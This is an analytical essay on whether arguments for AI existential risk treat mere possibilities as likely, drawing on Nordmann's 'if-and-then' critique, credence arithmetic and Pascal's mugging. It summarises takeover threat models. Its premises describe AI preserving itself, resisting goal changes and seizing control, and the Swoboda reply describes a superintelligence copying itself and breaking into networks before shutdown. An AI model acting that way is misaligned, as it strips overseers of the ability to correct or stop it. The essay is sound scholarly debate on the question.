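# Does reasoning about existential risk from AI treat mere possibilities as likely outcomes?

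## What does the critique claim?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that artificial intelligence could pose such a risk. The idea reached a wide public in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the field's best-known researchers signed it. By September 2026, some warnings included figures and dates. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%, and that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research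 Institute, called extinction "the most likely outcome".

Critics make two complaints about this reasoning. One, the inflation charge, is that it begins with an event that might happen, though nobody knows how probable it is, and ends by treating that event as something to expect. A man would make this mistake if he found a mole that could be cancer and started putting his affairs in order that evening, although he had learned nothing since that made cancer more likely.

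The generality charge is that "it might kill us, so be afraid" fits almost any technology, and so cannot show that AI in particular is dangerous. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, using the example of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The colleague could be acting out of kindness or plotting to poison everyone, and many conceivable motives fit the behaviour. But the same suspicion could fall on anyone, and the poisoning story is implausible without specific evidence of murderous intent. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and were replying to critics who had told them that their work would destroy the world.

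Defenders answer the generality charge by arguing that AI differs from most other inventions. Engineers made cars and aeroplanes safe by learning from accidents, but humanity probably gets only one chance with a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability in nearly every field, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). Barnett and colleagues do not accept this difference. They argue that genetically enhancing humans over many generations would also produce beings who could defeat everyone else, but that people could notice and correct problems at many stages along the way, and they expect the same of AI.

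### Possible, plausible, probable

An outcome is possible if nothing known rules it out. It is a mere possibility if there is also no evidence of how likely it is. An outcome is plausible if someone can describe a route to it that fits what people know and give reasons to take that route seriously, even if they can't put a number on its likelihood. It is probable, in the strict sense, if it is more likely than not.

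Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that claims about AI catastrophe can only be judged by their plausibility, because nobody can prove or disprove such a future in advance. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found bold claims that often lacked support. They ran their search in September 2024 and left out blogs and books, where much of the debate takes place.

A disaster with a 5% chance of happening is improbable, but it is far more than a mere possibility. One reader of a set of arguments from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, was asked in effect whether existential risk was likely. The reader often answered no, then noticed that the risk mentioned in one of the arguments was only 5%. The reader wrote that a credible but unlikely threat is worth hard work, while a near certainty might call for drastic measures soon.

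The numbers in this debate are mostly credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true has a credence of 0.1 in it. "P(doom)" is the informal name for someone's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, though definitions and time limits vary. People can't base this credence on a count of past cases, as insurers can with car accidents, because AI has never caused an extinction.

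Expected value connects credences to decisions. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives an example in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, though he says he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, which is 0.001 times a world population of about 8.3 billion. The result is the same whether the risk falls from 50% to 49.9% or from 0.2% to 0.1%, so people need to agree very little about how likely extinction is to accept it. They do need to accept that the mathematicians' work would reduce the risk by that much, which Gowers supposes but does not assert.

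### The case for AI catastrophe

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) sets out the usual argument in three premises before looking for weaknesses in it. Swoboda and colleagues give a five-step version. The two versions combine into roughly the following argument.

1. People will build AI systems more capable than the most capable human.
2. These systems are likely to pursue goals, because goal-directed systems are economically valuable and because training may produce them even when nobody intends it.
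3. Their goals will probably clash badly with human interests, because nobody knows how to specify what people want or how to make a trained system adopt it.
4. A system with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goals, since each of these helps it to reach the goal.
5. Systems of this kind would be able to take control from humans, either quickly or by gradually accumulating power.

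The usual illustration of the third premise is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Bostrom calls the fourth premise instrumental convergence.

Grace's objections mostly concern steps in the argument where a reason to think something could happen has to support the claim that it probably will. On the second premise, there may well be commercial pressure towards goal-directed systems, but nobody has measured how strong it is or how much goal-directedness a disaster requires. A system could make good plans for a supermarket chain without seizing every opportunity on Earth to raise its profits. The third premise requires that training copy human values badly enough to cause a catastrophe, not just imperfectly, and nobody knows how accurate a copy must be to avoid one. Grace compares values with faces. A face without a nose looks very wrong,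 but image generators trained on many faces hardly ever leave out the nose. She does not claim that these gaps in the argument are impossible to fill.

A little arithmetic shows how much room there is. The credence in the whole chain is the credence in the first premise, times the credence in the second given the first, and so on to the fifth. With 0.9 at every step the result is about 0.59. With 0.5 at every step it is about 0.03. Someone who nods at each premise as "believable" could land at either figure, and could easily come away with the higher one in mind after granting only the lower. (If there are other routes to catastrophe, the figure for this chain understates the total.)

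### Four readings of the inflation charge

Critics who say that an argument treats a mere possibility as likely may mean different things, and evidence for one reading may have no bearing on another.

On the logical reading, the critique claims that the argument starts with a condition, "if people build superhuman systems", and ends with a warning that leaves the condition out. Bareis and colleagues call this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional", a phrase they borrow from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann. Readers can test the claim by checking whether the arguments keep their conditions through to the conclusion. An author may be justified in dropping a condition after giving good evidence that it will hold.

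On the psychological reading, the critique claims that imagining a catastrophe in detail makes it seem more likely, which could be true even if the argument for the risk is flawless. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Scripps News that it was "very easy for me to imagine" a much smarter AI tricking a person into building and releasing a virus. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, calling the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" that appeals to "a certain childish style of thinking". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, worries about the reverse, that decision-makers do not imagine the danger vividly enough. None of these remarks shows that imagining a catastrophe has changed anyone's estimate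 of its likelihood, which would take experiments to establish.

Critics in the past two years have pressed the numerical reading hardest, arguing that the published figures are guesses. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, argued in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that killing off humanity would be harder than many people believe. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), he said that forecasts of extinction by AI pass for quantitative predictions by qualified experts but are "better understood as prophecies", each resting on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. The same article includes the RAND team's concession that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes the blunter remark that people who offer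 such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling".

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, or they become like religious arguments. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs a similar argument from the investor Marc Andreessen, that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof and that claims without testable hypotheses are speculation. His argument relies heavily on two premises he leaves implicit: that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim, and that the arguments for it are unfalsifiable. If the critique is read as being about numerical probabilities, evidence for or against it would come from how people arrive at their figures and whether anyone can check them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have written at length about this.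 If the critique is correct on that reading, it also counts against confident claims that the probability is tiny.

On the practical reading, the critique is that someone may honestly hold a credence of 0.01 and still support measures that would make sense only at 0.5. Some defenders do argue from possibility alone. Lovre's argument in *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* implies nothing about the likelihood of extinction and only "nods at the possibility", which Lovre feels should be enough. Bengio holds that uncertainty combined with such stakes calls for precaution, while the economist Tyler Cowen also starts from deep uncertainty but concludes that development should go ahead. Better forecasts alone would not settle this disagreement, because it also depends on the downsides of the precautions and on how to choose when probabilities are unclear.

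### The *Noema* essay and the reply to it

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023, is one of the fullest statements of the critique. Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, who work at universities in Montreal, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who works at Google, wrote it in response to the Center for AI Safety's statement. They grant that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is "not an impossibility" and that some research on it is worthwhile. But they deny that the risk deserves to be a global priority, and they ask what would have to happen for a purely hypothetical threat to become a realistic one.

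Their answer starts from biology. One species drives another to extinction, they write, by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the climate or habitat. Greater intelligence is not the deciding factor, since the spread of plants in the Late Devonian probably helped to cause a mass extinction of many animals cleverer than plants. They then apply the three mechanisms to AI.

The critique claims that AI does not compete with humans for resources, because humans supply its energy, chips and networks. A superintelligence would presumably see this and want to keep people alive. That would change only if machines took over mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories and the rest of the supply chain, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. AI cannot hunt people unless governments give it control of weapons of mass destruction. Its effect on the climate depends on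 how many data centres people choose to build. Each of these steps is a "checkpoint" where people would see that the danger was becoming more realistic and could intervene. One objection is that a superintelligence might manipulate people into taking the steps for it. The critique replies that the best defence is to work on the manipulation and fraud that AI already makes possible. It calls extinction "extremely unlikely" but gives no figure.

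The reply by Swoboda and colleagues, published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in March 2026, is the most careful so far. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.) They restate the checkpoint argument as premises and a conclusion: a threatening superintelligence can arise only by passing through several checkpoints, humans can intervene at each, and therefore humans can prevent the catastrophe. They then separate the checkpoints before a superintelligence exists from those after.

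Once a superintelligence exists, they think, the checkpoints offer little protection, because it would by definition plan and persuade far better than people do. It could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They find the earlier checkpoint, deciding not to build such a system, more promising, but it works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then agree to stop. New abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, developers understand little of how their models work, and no leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023.

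The reply is a stronger argument against the idea that humans can rely on the checkpoints than against the claim that extinction is unlikely. Much of it consists of things a superintelligence could or might do, and Swoboda and colleagues don't estimate how likely these are. They also say they are reconstructing a common line of thought, not the exact position of any one critic.

Another part of the *Noema* essay concerns how to choose which problems to prioritize. If extinction is infinitely bad, then any probability of it above zero gives an infinite expected loss, and extinction outranks every other problem however improbable it is. Richards and colleagues liken this to Pascal's wager, the argument that the threat of eternal damnation makes belief in God rational whatever the odds. They point out that an asteroid strike is a known existential risk, yet societies spend little on preventing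 one because the probability is low and other problems are more pressing. They add that most AI researchers would not want all AI research to stop, and infer that most do not really accept the wager. That inference drew on attitudes in 2023. Gulf News reported that by September 2026 several AI executives had endorsed slowing development for safety reasons.

Defenders can answer without appealing to infinities. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a 1% chance of people developing technology within a decade that humanity could not be confident of surviving is enough for a "credible near-term risk", and that such risks warrant urgent research and precautions. The 1% is the chance of building the technology, so the chance of extinction could be much lower. The post bases the figure on the idea that nobody can be confident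 such technology is more than a decade away. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety*, where the same argument appears, instead starts by considering all the future decades in which the technology could be developed, gives any single decade far less than 1%, and asks for evidence before raising the number.

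## How can an argument turn "if" into "then"?

On the logical reading of the inflation charge, a warning starts with a condition and later drops it. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007) gives the most exact account of how this happens. The paper is about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, and the hope that it would free people from ageing and other human limits. It is not about extinction, and it mentions AI only in passing. Nordmann criticised ethicists on both sides of the debate over whether such "enhanced" humans would be a good thing, because nobody had shown that this future was on its way.

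### The condition that disappears

Nordmann uses the term "if-and-then" for a statement that opens with a technology someone might develop and continues with a consequence that demands attention now. The technology looks improbable in the first half of the statement but inevitable by the second, and "an imagined future overwhelms the present". An example is the claim that if engineers can connect brains directly to machines, then machines could read people's minds, and this research already threatens their privacy. One of Nordmann's examples is about AI: if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, then criminal codes must change so that courts can hold machines responsible.

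Nordmann's clearest example is about immortality. He accepts that if people could ever conquer ageing and become immortal, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounted to murder. In the shortened form of the argument, anyone who questions whether biomedical research can bring about immortality within a relevant period is complicit in murder, and so everyone has a duty to support the research, however remote its chances.

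The original accusation applied only if the research had succeeded, whereas the short version requires only that somebody doubt the research, which is already true. The word "murder" made some sense when there was a treatment to withhold, but the short version uses it when no treatment exists.

Nordmann names nobody who has argued in quite this way. He quotes Aubrey de Grey, who advocates research against ageing, as saying he saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. A person could believe that without accusing doubters of anything. The example explains the slip well, but it isn't evidence of how often people make it.

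Milder cases are easier to find. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, the devices might match the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. The minutes give no view on whether the rate would hold. Nordmann objects that people thinking of Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, will hear "if present trends continue" as a near guarantee.

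Nordmann does not object to every alarming conditional. He compares his examples with the sentence that if current warming trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades, which he uses for its form and doesn't defend as a forecast. He writes that people responded to such warnings by asking whether the trend was real and whether they could stop it, not by working out an ethics for life in a flooded world. Those questions are about the past and present, and the answers determine whether the "if" will come true. The climate warning also didn't depend on new human abilities or scientific breakthroughs, whereas immortality would need both. Nordmann considers skipping the questions about present conditions to be part of foreshortening.

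### What follows from a possibility

Write A for the condition and B for the consequence. Someone who accepts "if A, then B", and also accepts that A is possible, may conclude that B is possible. Nothing stronger follows. To conclude that B will happen, they would need to know that A will happen, and to conclude that B is probable they would need a high enough probability for A. The probability of B by this route is

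P(A) × P(B given A).

Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone will build a certain kind of machine, and an 80% chance of disaster if they do. The probability of disaster by this route is 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016, or 1.6%. A reader who forgets the condition will think the probability is 80%, which is fifty times too high.

The reader's figure is too high by a factor of 1/P(A), so the size of the mistake depends only on how likely A is. If A had a probability of 0.9, the correct answer would be 72%, and a reader who remembered 80% would be close.

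A critic who shows that someone has dropped the condition has shown that 80% is unsupported, but not that the true probability is small. The disaster might also happen without A, so 1.6% is a minimum for the overall probability of B. And if nobody knows the probability of A, the probability of B by this route could be anywhere from 0 to 80%.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) states that if humanity died out in the next hundred years, the cause would be "exceedingly likely" to lie in something people had done. That probability assumes extinction happens, and the sentence gives no probability for extinction itself. But a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that extinction is likely, because "human extinction" and "exceedingly likely" appear close together.

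Nordmann thinks some writers make a further mistake to supply the missing probability of A, which is to treat "nobody knows" as "as likely as not". His example is a 2006 essay in which Nick Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as the opposite assumption. Bostrom concluded that it was important to consider the possibility that people would build intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann calls this an inference from lack of certainty to equal probability, and compares it to the creationist argument that if biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution, they should accept creationism as just another unproven theory.

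The passage doesn't fully support that reading. Bostrom concluded only that a possibility was worth considering. Someone can reject both of the assumptions he mentions and assign almost any probability in between. Nordmann's other objection is stronger. He argues that Bostrom invites readers to think about the consequences of intelligent machines when they could be looking for better information about whether anyone can build them.

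### What nature allows and what people can build

Nordmann traces many of these arguments to a confusion between two kinds of possibility. Something is physically possible if no law of nature forbids it, and technically possible if people can build it. Tiny robots that repair every damaged cell in an ageing body may break no law of nature, but that does not mean anyone knows how to make them. *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about a meeting where he presented his argument, quotes his complaint that he is "overtaxed" as a citizen if he must prepare for humans soon engineering "everything that does not contradict outright a few laws of nature".

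If A is possible only in the sense that no physical law forbids it, then B is possible only in that sense too. Someone who moves from that to "we could do it" has made a stronger claim without adding evidence.

What is technically possible changes over time, however. Nordmann cites Alasdair Urquhart, who in 2004 distinguished devices that people could physically construct from machines that exist only in the mathematical sense. His example of the second kind was a machine that succeeds at Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in written conversation. Two decades later, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* describes general-purpose models that can generate almost any content a talented human could. Urquhart was right that a mathematical proof doesn't show that anyone can build the machine, but his example is now outdated, and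 a claim that some future AI system is technically impossible could become outdated too.

Showing that a superintelligence is physically possible is easier than showing that people could build one. Human brains are physical systems that think, and no known law of nature rules out a physical system that thinks better. Evidence about present AI systems bears on whether engineers can build something far better. Even if we were confident that they could, we still wouldn't know how likely it is to happen, because people may decide not to build it.

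### Is concern a scarce resource?

Nordmann's other main charge is about priorities. Ethical concern, he writes, is "a scarce resource and must not be squandered on incredible futures". While ethicists were discussing machines that read thoughts, doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes relieve tremors or severe depression and can also change a patient's mood. He thought deep-brain stimulation deserved the ethicists' attention more.

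The editors of a book on nanotechnology defended speculation by arguing that even a remote possibility merits consideration if it would be disruptive enough. Raising a concern that turns out to be irrelevant, they suggested, does less harm than being caught unprepared. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) reply that this leaves out the other problems people could have worked on in the same time. They say that most of the ethics literature on nanotechnology was too futuristic, but they support this with two examples and don't count how many papers were speculative.

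In 2008, the philosopher Rebecca Roache answered the charge that ethicists waste concern on speculative scenarios. She argued that the amount of value at stake matters most, and that asking how speculative a scenario is distracts from this. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis weighs a loss by its probability, so a severe enough outcome can deserve preparation even when it is highly unlikely. She added that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios altogether, science would advance without ethical guidance.

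Suppose a family faces a 1.6% chance of losing a house worth £300,000. The expected loss is £4,800, so a precaution that removed the danger would be worth up to about that amount, and the family does not have to believe that the house will probably burn down to justify buying it. If they drop the condition and use 80%, however, they will value the same precaution at £240,000. Roache's method therefore needs an honest estimate of the condition's probability, which foreshortening discards.

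She did not try to answer Nordmann's complaint that speculative ethics makes scenarios look more probable than they are. She set it aside because, she argued, it was not by itself a compelling reason to stop speculating. Her reply and his complaint can both be correct. The point about opportunity costs does not refute her either, since a proper cost-benefit analysis would include them. But it does mean that showing a danger deserves some work does not show that it deserves more work than the alternatives.

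The same disagreement has returned over AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, takes Roache's side. It criticises a *Nature* editorial that treated existential risk from AI as a distraction, arguing that the editorial overlooked ordinary principles of risk management. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her co-authors (2024) take Nordmann's side, arguing that existential risk grabs headlines and so diverts attention from immediate threats, such as an unfair distribution of AI's benefits and harms. Researchers have since run an experiment to test whether it does divert attention.

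### Exploring a future without predicting it

Armin Grunwald, who studies the ethics of technology, defended speculation on narrower grounds. He accepts that ethicists have to rely on uncertain assumptions about the future and that these can make their conclusions arbitrary. But he thinks speculative ideas have a place in thinking about new technologies if people make clear what kind of knowledge each assumption rests on and stop calling the result applied ethics, the branch of ethics that helps people decide what to do. He prefers to call it explorative philosophy, the study of what a vision of the future means, what it implies about human beings and how anyone could know whether it is credible.

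This answers Nordmann's wholesale rejection of speculative ethics. Nordmann says near the end of his paper that it is not important to tell better scenarios from worse ones, because critics can simply examine current research. Grunwald wants people to make that distinction. The two are close on other points. Nordmann does not object to philosophers using strange scenarios to learn about human nature, so long as nobody mistakes the scenarios for foresight. Urueña (2022) makes a related criticism in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, that Nordmann treats all anticipation as an attempt to prepare for a known future. People also imagine futures to explore alternatives or to question the expectations that already guide research.

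Grunwald's defence doesn't justify calls for government action. Hannah Maslen wrote in an opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School that idealised technologies can yield theoretical knowledge but no practical recommendations. A writer who relies on Grunwald when warning about AI may explore how a superintelligence would behave, but can't go on to demand a ban. To justify a ban, the writer needs something like Roache's argument, along with some reason to think that the condition is probable enough.

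In his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith questions this division. He grants that thinking decades ahead is famously hard, but he believes people can do better than "brute agnosticism". He adds that people who care about the future and can influence it often bet on it through their actions, even if they never make a forecast. On this view, a government also makes a bet when it ignores a speculative danger until there is better evidence.

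### Does the analysis fit AI?

Bareis and colleagues apply Nordmann's phrase to scenarios of AI escaping human control. They took the idea fairly directly from him, since one of them, Reinhard Heil, had commented on his original paper. But Nordmann was writing about a different technology. In 2007, immortality and thought-reading machines needed breakthroughs that he considered theoretically possible at best, whereas capable AI systems already exist and are improving.

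Nordmann says that one sign of a reasonable extrapolation is that it underwrites research somebody is already paying for. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes start-ups whose software depends on AI models performing better than they do now. The prospect of more capable AI therefore passes one of Nordmann's own tests and is a legitimate subject for scrutiny, though investors can be wrong about what they will get.

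The condition in an argument for AI catastrophe usually has several parts, and some are closer to the evidence than others. "If AI systems keep improving" resembles the warning about the Netherlands, because people can measure the trend and ask what might stop it. "If a system far more capable than any human pursues goals of its own" goes beyond the trend and needs separate support. The essay criticizes much of the theory of existential risk as deterministic, because some of its proponents think they can predict the end of human life from the nature of a superintelligence, whatever the world around it is like. It recommends staying within a "technological horizon", the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from present AI systems and institutions, and asking which features of a system would make harm more likely.

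Nordmann's analysis applies to some passages more than others. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) keeps its assumption conditional. It discusses AI agents that are "by assumption capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation" and remains "agnostic as to whether such agents are realistic". Elsewhere it mentions that some experiments would increase the risk of extinction, "if such a risk indeed exists". This is close to what Grunwald asks for. The assumption doesn't show how likely extinction is, and the paper doesn't claim that it does.

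Bareis and colleagues quote a passage by Saavedra-Rivano, from one of the papers they reviewed, that divides the impact of AI into a short term and a longer term, separated by "the moment when AI entities would acquire self-consciousness". In the next sentence, Saavedra-Rivano concedes that people dispute whether such a state is "possible at all for machines", but keeps the division, which assumes a point when machines will become self-conscious rather than leaving open whether they will. The passage is about consciousness and doesn't predict extinction, but it makes the move that Nordmann describes.

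The mathematician Olle Häggström's paper *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) is harder to classify. Häggström considers the possibility that objective moral truths exist and that a superintelligence would discover them and act on them, with good results for humans. He writes that the argument for existential risk fails if this is true, but seems to work otherwise. He concludes that the possibility lowers the probability of catastrophe, but not to zero. Since he defines a risk as a nonzero probability that something will go wrong, he holds that superintelligent AI still poses an existential risk.

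Häggström keeps the condition and counts it as a reason to lower the probability. But on his definition, the conclusion would be equally correct whether the probability were one in ten or one in a billion. He worries that readers will underestimate the risk by taking "nonzero" to mean "very small", and he estimates the probability at roughly 10% over the next hundred years. He bases that estimate on a separate book-length argument, so readers can't derive it from the conditional alone.

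The word "risk" causes a similar difficulty outside academic papers. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) notes that a risk is commonly defined as a probability multiplied by an impact, and questions whether the word fits when the probability is a "sheer unknown". Bareis and colleagues report that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. The phrase has no "if" in it, and listeners could not tell from it whether the risk was a probability someone had estimated or a mere possibility.

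## What probability do those who warn about AI actually claim?

Warnings about AI fall into four kinds. Some give no probability, and some give a substantial one, such as 5 to 30%. Others treat catastrophe as nearly certain unless people change course. A few rest on a tiny probability multiplied by astronomical stakes. The charge of treating a mere possibility as likely is strongest against arguments from tiny probabilities. It is weakest against claims of near certainty, because someone who claims 95% already thinks catastrophe is likely, so a critic has to show that the premises lack support.

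### The 2023 statement

The phrase von der Leyen repeated comes from the one-sentence statement of May 2023. Its signatories wanted "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority", and they gave no probability. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

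The organisers deliberately kept the statement on extinction risk short. In their preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explain that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The statement gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it, as could someone who put it at 90%.

The statement assumes, without argument, that extinction is more than a mere possibility, but not that it is likely. Anyone who thought the chance was one in a trillion would have little reason to rank it with pandemics. The press release's headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", went further by comparing the risks themselves instead of the priority they deserve, and a reader could easily take "scale" to mean likelihood.

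### Substantial probabilities

The blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety put the chance of extinction within a decade at figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. None of them answered "one in a sextillion" and then argued that the risk still matters because an enormous number of people might live in the future. These were informal conversations, so they don't show how common each answer is. The blogger's own guess is about 1%, roughly the share of Americans in prison at any given time, and people reason about chances of that size without difficulty.

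In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) raised his estimate from the 3.38% he had published a year earlier. His new figure is slightly more than one in six. He doesn't expect a catastrophe, but few people would accept that chance of everyone dying.

If a figure like this is sound, alarm based on it does not exaggerate the risk. Any exaggeration could only have happened earlier, when someone turned arguments and hunches into a percentage. The charge that people treat mere possibilities as likely outcomes therefore depends on how they produce these figures.

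### Near certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, they write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor could conceivably save the friend, and they likewise don't mean the title as a claim of complete certainty.

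In a New York Times profile that Currier reposts, the reporter recalls first meeting Yudkowsky, who put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5%.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares keep their forecast conditional, predicting that everyone will die if companies rush to build AI smarter than humans and governments don't stop them. They think catastrophe is what normally follows from building such a system, so a critic who accuses them of inflating a mere possibility has missed their argument. A review in Lawfare makes the more relevant objection that their thesis depends on three questions they haven't settled: how hard it is to align an AI system with human aims, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman one.

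Someone who accepts this objection could still be very worried. If each of the three questions had an even chance of turning out badly, independently of the others, the probability of catastrophe would be 12.5%. The poison comparison doesn't settle these questions either, since people know what poison does because others have drunk it, and nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky dislikes the habit of exchanging P(doom) figures. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he proposes that people instead ask each other what minimum policy would prevent extinction, because the answers would reveal more about how they think the danger works.

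### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The remaining kind of argument works even if the probability is tiny. It derives from a wager that the mathematician Blaise Pascal proposed in the 17th century. *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, a Philosophy Now article about AI, sets out the original. If God rewards believers with eternal happiness, belief brings an infinite benefit and requires only a finite number of hours of worship. Suppose the chance that God exists is one in a million. A millionth of infinity is still infinite, so the expected value of belief is infinite. The same is true if the chance is one in a trillion. Leaving aside rival gods who might punish the same belief, the wager fails only if the probability is exactly zero.

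*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue that produces the same trouble with finite numbers. Yudkowsky had named the problem two years earlier. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses because he puts the chance that the man would keep his word at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal refuses again, because a stranger is far less likely to pay back a fortune than a small sum. So far, reasoning by expected value has led him to sensible decisions.

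The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the man has them, and would use them to keep any promise he made, at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, or 10¹⁸. The expected gain is

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days,

less the one day that the wallet is worth. Pascal can't find a flaw in the sum and hands over his wallet.

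Pascal will almost certainly get nothing in return. If he met 10 quadrillion such muggers, he could expect one of them to be telling the truth. He could escape the problem if his credence fell as fast as the promises grew, as it did when the mugger was offering money. At a credence of one in 10¹⁸, the offer would be worth exactly what Pascal would give up, and Yudkowsky has said he would assign an even lower probability to a random stranger having such powers. But Bostrom's Pascal has named a single credence for any promise, so the mugger can always promise enough to make the deal look worthwhile.

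Kosonen gives a version without a mugger in *Expected Value Fanaticism*. Charity A will certainly save one life. Charity Z has a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives, which is ten lives in expectation. Someone who maximizes expected value gives to Charity Z and lets a person die, even though the gift will almost certainly save no one. Philosophers call this willingness to trade a sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous one "fanaticism".

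### Astronomical stakes

Bostrom made a similar calculation in earnest in a 2013 paper, which the forum post *help me understand this expected value calculation* quotes. He estimates that a technologically mature civilisation could produce at least 10⁵² future lives, and gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves an expected 10⁵⁰ lives. He considers reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. Multiplying the two gives 10³⁰ lives.

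Bostrom wrote that this reduction was worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is only 10²⁰ lives. The forum poster noticed the discrepancy, and a reply confirmed the larger figure. The error is a factor of ten billion but makes no difference to Bostrom's conclusion, which shows how little that conclusion depends on evidence.

As in Gowers's example, the result depends on the size of the reduction in risk, not on how likely extinction is, so Bostrom is not treating extinction as likely. But anyone who relies on this calculation alone will give extinction the same priority as a likely danger, whatever its probability, which is the practical reading of the inflation charge.

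The 1% in the sum needs support as well. In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to people who supply such numbers without much evidence. He quotes Richard Yetter-Chappell's view that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. Thorstad imagines a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. People can invent countless mutually exclusive futures, and since their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, most of them must be very improbable. Anyone who gives one of them a 1% chance therefore needs to argue for that number.

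Thorstad objects that people assign a mere possibility a probability of 1% because 1% sounds modest. He is writing about claims such as enormous future populations, but his objection is almost exactly the charge that reasoning about AI risk inflates mere possibilities. Yetter-Chappell replies that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default.

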